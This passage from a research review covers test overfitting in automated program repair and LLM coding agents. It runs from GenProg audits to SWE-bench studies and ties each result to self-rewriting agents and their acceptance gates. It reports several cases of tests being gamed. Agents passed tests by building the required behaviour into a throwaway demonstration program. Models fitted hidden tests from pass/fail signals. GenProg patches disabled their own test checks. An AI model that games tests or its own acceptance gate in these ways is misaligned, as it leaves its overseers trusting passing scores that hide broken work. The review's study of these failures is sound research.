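The students overfit as well. An automatic grader reported how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not which ones, and they could resubmit as often as they liked until the deadline. On KLEE's tests, the students' fixes were not significantly better than the tools' patches, though the students' fixes varied more in quality. So overfitting affected people who had read the assignment and could think about what the program was for, as well as tools that edited code at random.

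### Real bugs in Java projects

Results from 20-line programs with seven tests might not hold for real software. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues therefore ran four tools on 357 bugs from five open-source Java projects. Two of the tools were Java versions of GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. The others, Par and SimFix, make edits modelled on fixes by human developers.

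The tools used the projects' own tests to select patches. The researchers generated the held-out suites with a program called EvoSuite and took the expected answers from the developers' fixed version of the code. 106 of the bugs were patched by at least one tool, and 71 of these had a held-out suite that covered the relevant code well enough. The median suite contained 648 tests.

On average, 74 percent of patches failed at least one held-out test. The patched programs passed about 96 percent of these tests, while the unpatched programs had passed 98.3 percent. A single bug affects only a small part of a large program, so almost everything a careless patch changes was already working.

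The next table shows how many patches failed a held-out test, and how often each tool's best patch for a bug made the program better or worse. For the remaining bugs, the best patch did neither.

| Tool | Patches that failed a held-out test | Best patch improved the program | Best patch made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 76% | 33% | 24% |
| Par | 86% | 20% | 40% |
| SimFix | 54% | 46% | 17% |
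| TrpAutoRepair | 81% | 32% | 42% |

These figures overstate how well the tools would do in practice, because someone without the held-out tests could not have picked out the best patch. Even so, 28 percent of the best patches did more harm than good. SimFix, the newest tool, improved programs almost three times as often as it damaged them, while Par damaged them twice as often as it improved them. Whether repair harms a good program therefore seems to depend heavily on the quality of the proposed changes, not just on how good the program already is.

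The expected answers came from the developers' version, so a patch that solved the problem in a different but acceptable way could count as wrong. The analysis also excluded the 35 bugs without an adequate second suite, so the results may not apply to code that is hard to test.

### Do better tests give better patches?

The two studies disagree about whether higher coverage (the share of a program's code that the tests execute) reduces overfitting. In the 2015 experiment, patches built with more of the instructor's tests passed more of the held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues took this as evidence that it does.

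Motwani and colleagues found that test coverage and the number of tests had almost no effect on patch quality. They built subsets of the developers' test suites with different levels of coverage, then estimated the effect of each factor separately. More tests gave slightly better patches, but higher coverage was associated with slightly worse patches for three of the four tools. They estimated that raising coverage by 50 percentage points would lower a GenProg patch's score on the held-out tests by about 1 point.

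Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. The 2015 study varied the number of tests as a proxy for coverage, while the Java study measured coverage directly. The Java subsets also kept every test that revealed the bug, while the 2015 subsets dropped some of them. Suite size may matter too, since losing five of seven tests removes most of the information a tool has about a program, while losing half of several hundred may not. Coverage also measures only whether a test ran a line of code, not whether it checked the result. For the same reason, an evolve set that exercises all of an agent's scaffold could miss harmful changes.

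The results are more consistent on who should write the tests, and mostly favor people over test generators. In the 2015 experiment, patches built with the instructor's tests passed about 80 percent of KLEE's, but patches built with KLEE's tests passed only about 50 percent of the instructor's. The two groups of patches faced different held-out tests, so part of the gap may be a difference in difficulty. In the Java study, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair also produced better patches with tests written by people, although the comparison rests on 12 bugs for one tool and 13 for the other. Par did better with generated tests, but on just two bugs. For 31 of 68 bugs, the generated tests did not detect the bug. Tests written by language models can also reject correct patches. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the set-up that rejected the most wrong patches accepted only half of the correct ones.

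### Repair by reasoning

GenProg and similar tools generate candidate patches and test which ones pass. Other tools work out what a patch must do before writing it. Angelix, a leading example, replaces a suspicious expression in the program with an unknown. It then runs the program on a test and calculates which values of the unknown would produce the right output, a technique called symbolic execution. From these values, it builds an expression that produces them and stays close to the original code.

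Semantics-based repair overfits too. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, tested Angelix on part of IntroClass and on Codeflaws, a collection of small programs from programming contests. On IntroClass, 61 of Angelix's 81 patches failed at least one held-out test, as did 44 of 81 on Codeflaws. Three variants of the method did worse on both collections.

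One of their examples shows why. A faulty median program had two suspicious conditions. Angelix deduced that both had to be false for the input 6, 2, 8, and wrote a patch that made them false. The patched program then failed on 8, 2, 6. Once the selecting tests included that input, Angelix deduced that one of the conditions had to be true there, and found a correct patch. Both deductions were correct, but the first test alone was not enough to determine the right patch.

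More tests did not reliably solve the problem. On IntroClass, 84 percent of Angelix's patches overfit with a quarter of the selecting tests, and 75 percent still did with all of them. Angelix did about as well with tests generated by KLEE as with the instructor's, but two of the variants did clearly worse with KLEE's.

These programs were again tiny, and the Codeflaws programs had only three selecting tests on average. Still, the result is relevant to self-rewriting agents, because a language model also reasons about code instead of editing it at random. Better reasoning helps a tool use the evidence in its tests, but doesn't add evidence about behavior the tests don't cover.

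### Language models on SWE-bench

Besides the tests, a language model can use the issue and what it has learned from a great deal of other code. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues at IBM (2026) examined how much difference this extra evidence makes. They used 449 SWE-bench tasks and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each task, one existing system wrote a patch and another wrote a test based on the issue. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden and were used to judge the patches.

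With Claude, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of those (21.8 percent) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed the generated test, and 58 of those (33.0 percent) failed the hidden tests.

The researchers then asked the models to fix the patches that had failed the generated test. A model could see the test and revise either the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. Another 22 of Claude's patches then passed the generated test, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests. Among all patches that passed the generated test, including the earlier ones, the share that were wrong rose to 25.5 percent for Claude and 35.9 percent for GPT-4o.

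One of these tasks concerned Django, a tool for building websites. Its administration pages displayed data in Python's notation, with single quotes, when they should have used JSON, which has double quotes. Claude's revised patch converted the data to JSON and passed the generated test, which used the example from the issue. But for data with no valid JSON form, the patch displayed an empty placeholder, while the hidden test required Python's notation.

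The 14 failures out of 22 are a better comparison with the older tools than the 21.8 percent. The system that wrote the first patches had not seen the generated tests, so the lower figure mainly indicates how often an independent test misses a mistake. Only the revised patches came from changing code until a particular test passed, as GenProg does. Of these, 64 percent of Claude's and 59 percent of GPT-4o's were wrong, not far below the 74 percent in the Java study. But the sample is small, and the tasks were presumably harder than average because the first attempt had failed.

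Revision still solved more tasks than it broke. Eight of Claude's 22 revised patches passed the hidden tests, seven of them for tasks that had been unsolved. Two other tasks went from solved to unsolved, so the net gain was five tasks, or about 1 percent of the total.

The models still overfit when they could not see the generated test. When the researchers told them only whether a patch had passed, fewer revised patches passed, and between 57 and 72 percent of those were wrong. The models could fit a test they had never read using only a pass-or-fail signal, and a self-rewriting agent gets a similar signal from its evolve set.

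Ahmed and colleagues also tried giving the models the benchmark's hidden tests for the issue, which developers would not normally have. This raised the number of tasks Claude solved only from 229 to 243. Of the patches that now passed these tests, 5.8 percent of Claude's and 11.3 percent of GPT-4o's broke something else in the project. Even with these nearly ideal tests, most of the unsolved tasks stayed unsolved because the models could not find a patch that passed.

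The hidden tests are imperfect. The tasks come from the version of SWE-bench that OpenAI later stopped using, partly because some of its tests fail working solutions, so some of the 50 patches counted as wrong may be correct. Some patches that passed may contain faults that no test covers. Both models are also much less capable than current ones.

### Agents in 2026

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with newer agents and much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads JSON files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature on its own, while the hidden tests combined features. For example, a hidden test for the database task might join two tables, group the results and filter them in one query. The written specification required such combinations to work, and a reference solution passed both sets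 of tests.

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. The gap was larger for weaker models, but the strongest had one too. Claude Code, for instance, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests with each of the three search strategies the researchers used. The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length accounted for only a fifth of the variation.

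More rounds of search did not close the gap, and in several settings widened it. One strategy always kept the version with the best visible score, much as an acceptance gate would. It produced the largest gap for the agent Codex but did comparatively well for another agent, OpenCode.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which usually means exploiting a flaw in how a system is scored. The measurement doesn't establish that, because an agent that honestly tried to build a kernel, and got each part working but not the whole, would produce the same gap. Either way, the result is just as misleading for anyone relying on the visible tests.

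Feedback can't correct a fault that no visible test reveals. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6 and 18.8 percent of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones. In one set-up, a model could revise 55 programs in response to test results. All 55 passed the visible tests, so it revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests.

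Seeing the tests can still help. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that models solved more programming problems when they could see some of the tests, and more still when they could see all of them. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents asked to write a software library without access to the tests built too little of it. With access, they passed the tests by putting the required behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program, and left the library itself unused or missing.

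In the experiment most like self-rewriting, agents extended their own earlier code. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop 73 software features in two to ten stages each. The agents wrote and ran their own tests. *FeatureArc* also scored every stage with hidden tests, but it never showed the agents the results and did not undo failed stages before the next ones began.

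Passing the agents' own tests was very weak evidence that the code was right. Of the stages that ended with these tests passing, 52.7 percent also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages. The published figures imply that the agents' tests ended in a pass for about 77 percent of the correct stages and 70 percent of the wrong ones. Unfair hidden tests don't seem to explain this. In 60 sampled stages where the agent had tested every requirement and still failed, the first requirement it missed was always stated in the specifications or followed from them or from the existing code.

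The results on damage to working code are more encouraging, and they show the clearest change since 2015. Agents broke existing behaviour in only 3.3 percent of the runs where the new feature worked, and in 11.1 percent of all runs. This counts against a simple version of the prediction that changes to good programs mostly do harm. Current agents, unlike GenProg, are evidently capable enough to leave most working code intact.

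Mistakes in the new code were much more persistent. Agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 70.2 percent of stages that followed a success, but only 22.6 percent of those that followed a failure. Differences in difficulty could explain some of this gap, but it was nearly as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. In 95 percent of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed an error in 50 stages and deliberately repaired it in 34, or about 3.5 percent of the stages that followed a failure. The earlier calculation of accumulated harm assumed that each change had a 10 percent chance of removing a given fault. At 3.5 percent, the number of faults would level off almost three times as high. For a self-rewriting agent, the low rate matters mainly for faults that its evolve set doesn't measure, since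 a falling score would reveal the others.

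## Audits of patches that had been counted as correct

Auditors take patches that a published study counted as successes, rerun them, read each one, and write a new test wherever they suspect a fault. An audit can show what is wrong with a patch, which a score from a held-out test suite doesn't, and can find faults that the suite's tests don't cover. In 2015, Qi and colleagues carried out the first systematic audit in program repair and overturned the field's best-known result.

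### GenProg's 55 repairs

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, for about $8 each. Two other tools' developers reported similar results on the same benchmark: 54 fixes for AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice, and fixes for all 24 bugs attempted with RSRepair (also called TrpAutoRepair).

Qi and colleagues applied the published patches, ran the programs on the original test inputs and compared the results with the correct output. GenProg had produced 414 patches for the 55 bugs, often several for one bug. Of these patches, 304 gave a wrong result on at least one test they had supposedly passed. For 37 of the bugs, no patch passed all the tests.

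| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the false passes came from what Qi and colleagues call weak proxies, tests that check for an easier sign of success than correct output. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which is zero if it reports no error. This let through 137 of the 304 bad patches.

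The PHP tests were faulty too. PHP's test script is written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of PHP, so each patch could affect its own test results. GenProg also read only part of the status code, and that part stays at zero when a program crashes. A patch could therefore pass a test by making PHP crash, or by making the script report success after a failure. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 28 PHP bugs, but only 5 of these had a patch that actually passed the tests.

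GenProg edited statements at random and could not cheat deliberately, but some of its edits happened to disable the check. Similarly, if an agent that rewrites its own scaffold can change the code that its acceptance gate runs on, selection may favour versions that break the gate, whatever the agent is trying to do. Running the gate on separate code prevents this, but it does not fix tests as weak as libtiff's.

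### A tool that can only delete

Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, five were correct. Many looked complicated, but reading them showed that 104 of the 110 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or as returning from a function or exiting the program early. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature was enough to pass.

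Some of these deletions did serious damage. One libtiff bug was a badly written check for integer overflow, and the patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. Other deletions were easier to defend. The web server lighttpd refused to start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting, and the patches made it start anyway.

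To find out how much GenProg's search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. It never considered more than 1,700 candidate patches for a bug. Most of its successes were on bugs that the developers had also fixed by deleting something.

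Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but its wrong patches can help a person locate a bug. In 13 of the 24 cases where Kali's patch was plausible but wrong, the patch changed the same line as the developers' fix. Kali is more important as a baseline. On this benchmark, years of work on evolutionary search had produced nothing better than deletion. A similar baseline would be useful for self-rewriting agents, because an agent deserves credit for its edits only if they beat trivial edits selected by the same gate.

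When Qi and colleagues ran GenProg again with stronger tests, it first produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found no patches. They suggest that the correct patches may lie outside the set that GenProg's edits can produce, or that its search may be too inefficient to find them. The first explanation seems more likely, because GenProg's edits could produce only three of the 20 correct patches that a later tool's edits could produce. GenProg had already found correct patches for two bugs, so a perfect search would probably have added very little.

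Other audits from the period had similar results. Qi and colleagues also checked the patches for 11 bugs in two early GenProg papers and judged those for nine of the bugs wrong. The two correct patches were for sample programs of fewer than 30 lines. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), another group inspected 84 patches for Java programs by hand and found correct ones for only nine bugs.

GenProg's developers replied to Qi and colleagues on the website of their benchmark, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*. They conceded that some of the test suites, especially libtiff's, were too weak to support strong claims about correctness. They said they had relied on each project's own tests because they lacked the knowledge to capture its developers' intentions themselves. This is a reasonable answer for libtiff, but not for PHP, where the problem was how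 GenProg ran the tests. In the paper accompanying the benchmark, Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues report that they had since enlarged it to 185 bugs and made its validation more rigorous.

### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

Tools that used evidence beyond the tests did better on the same 105 bugs. Prophet, which learned from past human fixes what successful patches tend to look like, produced correct patches for 14 of them. Language models have learned from far more code than Prophet, and audits of their patches find much lower error rates than the 2015 audits did. An early audit covered 251 patches by SWE-agent, a scaffold running GPT-4. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), 12.75 percent of those patches were wrong but passed the tests.

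*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three later agents on SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version with 500 tasks. Together the agents produced 877 patches that counted as solutions. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 percent of the patches failed.

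They then used a tool they call PatchDiff to look for faults that none of the developers' tests would catch. It finds functions that depend on the changed code, shows a language model both the agent's patch and the developers' fix, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to discard tests with unstable results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6 percent.

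A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it mistook their coordinates for imaginary numbers. The developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points with imaginary coordinates too. GenProg made the same kind of repairs to libtiff.

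An undecided case came from Matplotlib, a charting library. Saving a figure to a file caused a crash because the figure's canvas could not be saved. The agent's patch left the canvas out, so a reloaded figure had none, while the developers' fix kept it available after reloading. The issue had asked only for the crash to be fixed.

Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from the 77 cases that about 11 percent of the passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31 percent. A larger sample would not narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes from issues where the user didn't make clear what they wanted.

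The agents also made different mistakes from GenProg's. When their patches behaved differently from the developers' fix, an extra change was the cause five times as often as a missing one. Extra changes caused 8 of the 22 definite errors.

### Tests designed to catch wrong patches

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) took a more aggressive approach. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 and had GPT-5 strengthen the tests in two stages. In the first stage, the model wrote tests for code connected to the developers' fix and loosened any that seemed to require one particular implementation. In the second, it wrote deliberately faulty variants of the fix and added a new test to catch each variant that passed all the existing tests.

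The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8 percent, including at least one patch in half of the tasks. The average score fell by 14.6 points. The top agent fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and dropped to fifth place, while the second-place agent moved up to first with 65.4 percent. All 30 agents changed rank, but the top five had started within 2.4 points of one another, so small differences in score were enough to reorder them. An earlier set of extra tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same patches and still changed the ranks of 24 agents. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, so the original tests broadly separated strong agents from weak ones. They were much less reliable for choosing between two good agents, which an acceptance gate has to do.

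Yu and colleagues classified 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. *Probe to Generate* (2026), which describes a similar method, gives an example of an incomplete fix in Django. The patch changed how Django escapes special characters in web pages but not the code that later processes web addresses containing them. The project's tests checked only the escaping.

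Higher coverage contributed little. The model's first tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks, and further tests aimed at the lines they had missed raised the number only to 198. Adding the tests aimed at faulty variants raised it to 251. Similarly, Motwani and colleagues found that coverage had almost no effect on the quality of patches in Java. This suggests that the designer of an evolve set gains more from imagining plausible wrong versions than from trying to cover every line.

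The figure of 19.8 percent may be too high. Yu and colleagues checked the new tests by hand and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required details specific to the developers' own solution. They corrected these tests, but the 53 tasks still account for 23 percent of all rejections. Excluding those tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15 percent.

Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because, unlike the developers' fix, they did not convert a database password to text. The conversion matters only if the password isn't already text. Yu and colleagues count the 25 patches as wrong, while Wang, Pradel and Liu might have classed some of them as undecided. This difference in standards probably explains part of the gap between 11 and 20 percent, although the two studies also covered different agents.

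If someone used these tasks with their original tests as an evolve set, a version of an agent that skips awkward checks could score as well as one that corrects them, and selecting by score would then not favor the one that corrects them.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Unfair tests cause the opposite error by rejecting correct patches. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of such tests and because tasks had leaked into training data. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. In 35.5 percent of these tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. For example, one task was to add support for type annotations to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so every solution that used another name failed.

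In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue hadn't requested. One SymPy fix had dealt with three issues. The task described only one of them, but its tests covered all three.

A model can pass tests that require details missing from the issue if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the text of some tasks or their fixes from memory.

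This gives a rough estimate of the ceiling described in the fourth prediction. About 82 of the 500 tasks had serious flaws. If nobody could solve those by fair means, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, not far above the 80.9 percent the best model had reached by then. Selecting agents for still higher scores would increasingly favour good memory and lucky guesses about names. The estimate is uncertain, however, because the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed.

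OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too, some with tests that were too strict and others with tests that were too lax. The company withdrew its recommendation. Yu and colleagues had already tried their method on 150 tasks from the same benchmark, where it lowered scores by 16.5 points on average.

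### Patches that maintainers would not merge

A project may not want a patch even if it works. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 patches. Five language models had written these patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted, without being told who had written each patch.

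The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human patches, although all of them had already been merged into the project. METR treated this as the highest achievable rate and scaled the models' results to match. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests, and the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores.

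Maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but others only because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The rejections therefore don't show that half of the passing patches were wrong. Much of the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, for instance, came from patches that went from failing the tests to falling short only on quality. The models also had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after comments. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of these problems. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is also well behind current ones.

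Code quality may matter more for an agent that edits its own scaffold than for one that fixes a single issue. Later versions have to read and change the code earlier versions wrote, so untidy code could slow improvement even if it changed no test results when the agent accepted it. None of these audits measured this effect.

METR also asked the maintainers about 31 patches, for 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They would have accepted a patch for only one of the issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that most of the tasks it audited had unfair tests. The difference may partly be because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's sample included patches from weaker models, which often fail because they are wrong. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong for other reasons. With only 27 issues, chance could also account for some of the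 difference.

### How far to trust the auditors

The share of wrong patches that an audit finds depends on how thoroughly the auditors check. UTBoost rejected 1 percent of the 11,041 patches, and SWE-ABS rejected 20 percent of the same patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 studies of how researchers check patches but gives no overall error rate, because the samples and standards differ too much. It recommends that auditors keep "uncertain" as a separate verdict, as Wang, Pradel and Liu did.

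A patch can be correct without matching the developers' fix. In one study, 45 of 177 correct patches had different code from the developers' version, and some changed a different part of the program.

Verdicts that a patch is wrong are easier to check than verdicts that it is correct, which usually mean only that the auditors found nothing wrong. For every patch they called wrong, Qi and colleagues supplied a test that it fails. Anyone can run that test, so the only thing left to dispute is whether its expected output is reasonable. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that correctness can be hard to define in general but considered it clear for these bugs.

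People can easily miss such faults. In an earlier experiment, developers answered questions about code patched by GenProg as accurately as questions about code patched by humans, and with less effort. The experimenters took this as a sign that GenProg's patches were easy to maintain. Qi and colleagues point out that most of these patches simply removed code, and that nothing indicated that any of the developers had noticed the patches were wrong.

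Expert review is also slow, so people could audit only a sample of the changes that a fast self-rewriting agent makes. AI auditors could cover more, and OpenAI used them alongside the engineers on SWE-Bench Pro. The AI audit, in which a researcher made the final decision, marked 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers marked 249. The two disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the AI audit in only 4.1 percent. If the engineers were right, the AI auditors were weakest at spotting the tests that let wrong patches through.

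## Measurements of program space and of long optimisation runs

An audit shows whether the patches a tool delivered are correct, but not what other patches the tool could have delivered. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied this for SPR and Prophet, two repair tools they had built. They generated all the patches the tools could produce and looked for the correct ones.

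SPR and Prophet make the same edits. They can tighten or loosen a condition, make a statement conditional, insert an early exit, replace one variable or constant with another, or copy a statement and alter it. The tools differ only in the order they try patches. SPR follows hand-written rules, while Prophet starts with patches that resemble past fixes by human developers.

### Counting the patches within reach

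GenProg's benchmark lists 105 bugs, but Long and Rinard judged that 36 of these were deliberate changes to what the programs did, so they studied the other 69. In the baseline, both tools edit the 200 statements most likely to be at fault. Long and Rinard also tried fewer and more statements (up to 2,000), richer conditions such as comparisons between two variables, and richer replacement values such as the sum of two variables. This gave 16 versions of the search space for each bug. If any version contained a correct patch, they ran both tools on all 16 for up to 12 hours each and recorded every patch that passed the tests.

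The baseline contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69 bugs, and the widest version contained one for 24. For 15 of those 24 bugs, no version contained more than one correct patch, and no bug had more than four in any version.

Wrong patches that passed the tests were far more common. Outside PHP, Prophet's baseline runs found 2,564 passing patches, of which 7 were correct, or one in 366. For PHP, they found 285 passing patches, of which 18 were correct, or one in 16. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other project had. (GenProg had the same PHP tests but ran them incorrectly.)

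Expanding the search space added correct patches for five more bugs, but both tools produced fewer correct patches than before. The table covers only bugs that have a correct patch in the search space.

| | SPR, baseline | SPR, widest | Prophet, baseline | Prophet, widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch within reach | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| Correct patch passed first | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong patch passed first | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
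| Nothing passed in 12 hours | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Some of the losses came from a lack of time, since the widest space held more than twelve times as many candidates. Faster computers would help with that, but not when a wrong patch passes the tests first. The richer conditions show this second effect separately. With 200 statements, they put no further bugs within reach, and Prophet never ran out of time on a bug it could have fixed, but its correct results fell from 15 to 11 because more wrong patches passed before the right one. The richer replacement values put one more bug within reach, and Prophet still got 15 right.

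Widening the search lowered p, the share of proposals that are correct in the earlier formula, while the tests stayed the same. A good ordering can make up for part of this. A developer who read the first ten passing patches for each bug would find a correct patch for 16 bugs with Prophet's baseline ordering, compared with about 12 or 13 if the same patches were in random order. Nearly all of the advantage was outside PHP, where Prophet's order led to five correct patches and random order to about two. For PHP, the figures were 11 and 10.4. Knowing what a typical fix looks like therefore helped most where the tests were weak.

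An agent that writes itself a new tool also widens its search, and it must do so to keep improving. These results suggest that a wider search can make the outcome worse unless the tests or the proposals improve too. However, the evidence covers only 24 bugs, and both repair tools return the first patch that passes the tests, whereas an acceptance gate usually compares scores.

### Random changes that pass every test

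In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random changes to 22 programs that already passed all their tests. They deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code, much as GenProg does, and only changed code that at least one test executed. On average, 36.8 percent of the altered versions still compiled and passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 percent.

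An altered program that still passes its tests can be interpreted in two ways. In mutation testing, engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them, so a pass usually indicates a gap in the tests. Schulte and colleagues, who included two of GenProg's developers, argue instead that software is robust, because many different programs can serve the same purpose.

Their best evidence comes from four small sorting programs whose ten tests executed all the code. About 27 percent of random changes to these programs still passed the tests. The researchers examined 35 of the passing versions of one program, a bubble sort, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that had no effect on the result, and most of the rest added or removed something redundant. A test suite strict enough to catch all these changes would reject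 correct programs.

However, their data also suggest that weak tests played a part. The average survival rate was 27 percent for the sorting programs, 30 percent for four programs with more than a thousand tests each, and 44 percent for real-world software, whose tests executed only about 38 percent of the code. For the audio encoder oggenc, switching to another test suite raised the survival rate of changes to its machine instructions from 22 to 72 percent. (The second suite executed more of the program, so the changes also fell in different places.)

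The most suspicious figure is for tiff, an image software package, where 90 percent of changes to machine instructions passed the tests. For comparison, Schulte and colleagues wrote a test suite for bubble sort that checked only whether the program compiled and ran without crashing, and 85 percent of changes passed it. Tiff's ten tests may therefore have checked little more than that.

Both interpretations are probably partly right. About a quarter of random changes seem harmless in small, well-tested programs, and weak tests plausibly account for much of the excess in larger ones. The researchers did not inspect the surviving changes in the larger programs by hand, so the size of that excess is uncertain.

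Some surviving changes even fix bugs. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 altered versions of each program that passed its existing tests. Of the 55,000 versions, 207 happened to fix a planted bug, and together they fixed 12 of the 55 bugs. But the researchers did not count how many versions had broken something the tests didn't cover. The experiment therefore can't test the second prediction, which is about whether random changes that pass the tests do more good than harm.

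Harmless changes can also accumulate. Starting from an insertion sort of fewer than 200 machine instructions, the researchers made random changes and kept only versions that passed every test. After accumulating 250 changes this way, the programs were longer, and a larger share of further changes left their results unaffected. Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues found that single changes to three small Python programs also often left the share of tests passed the same.

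If a self-rewriting agent's acceptance gate accepts ties, the agent's scaffold could drift in the same way, changing a great deal while its score stays the same. This might help the search, because a harmless change can make possible an improvement that no single edit could reach. But any behaviour that the evolve set doesn't measure could get worse as the scaffold drifts.

### Errors that fade before the output

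A test can run changed code without detecting the change, because computing usually destroys information. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so the original numbers can't be recovered from the result, and multiplying by zero erases the other number. An error deep inside a program may therefore disappear before it reaches the output. William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, calls this failed disruption propagation.

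In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (2022), Langdon measured how often disrupting a program's intermediate results leaves its output unchanged. The study used ten programs that compute the Fibonacci sequence, ranging from 771 to 131,159 operations. They came from genetic programming, which evolves whole programs from random beginnings. Langdon replaced the intermediate result at every point in each program with a random number, on each of 20 test inputs. Of these 9.7 million disruptions, 99.7 percent left the output unchanged. Adding 1 to the intermediate result instead gave a similar percentage.

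The share of disruptions that survive falls roughly exponentially with the number of operations they must pass through:

share surviving d levels ≈ e^(−d/k), with k between about 3 and 5

After ten levels, between 4 and 14 percent of disruptions survive, and after 14 to 23 levels about 1 percent do. Langdon concludes that a check should be within about five to seven levels of such errors to detect most of them.

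These percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary software. The programs had evolved for 1,000 generations without a size limit and contained much redundant code. In the smallest program, disruptions at 7.5 percent of points changed at least one output, compared with 0.03 percent in one of the larger ones. But programs written by people can also tolerate surprising faults. Shape of Code's blog post *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the stopping condition of 326 loops in the email program Pine. Pine behaved oddly in places, but the researchers could still send and receive email.

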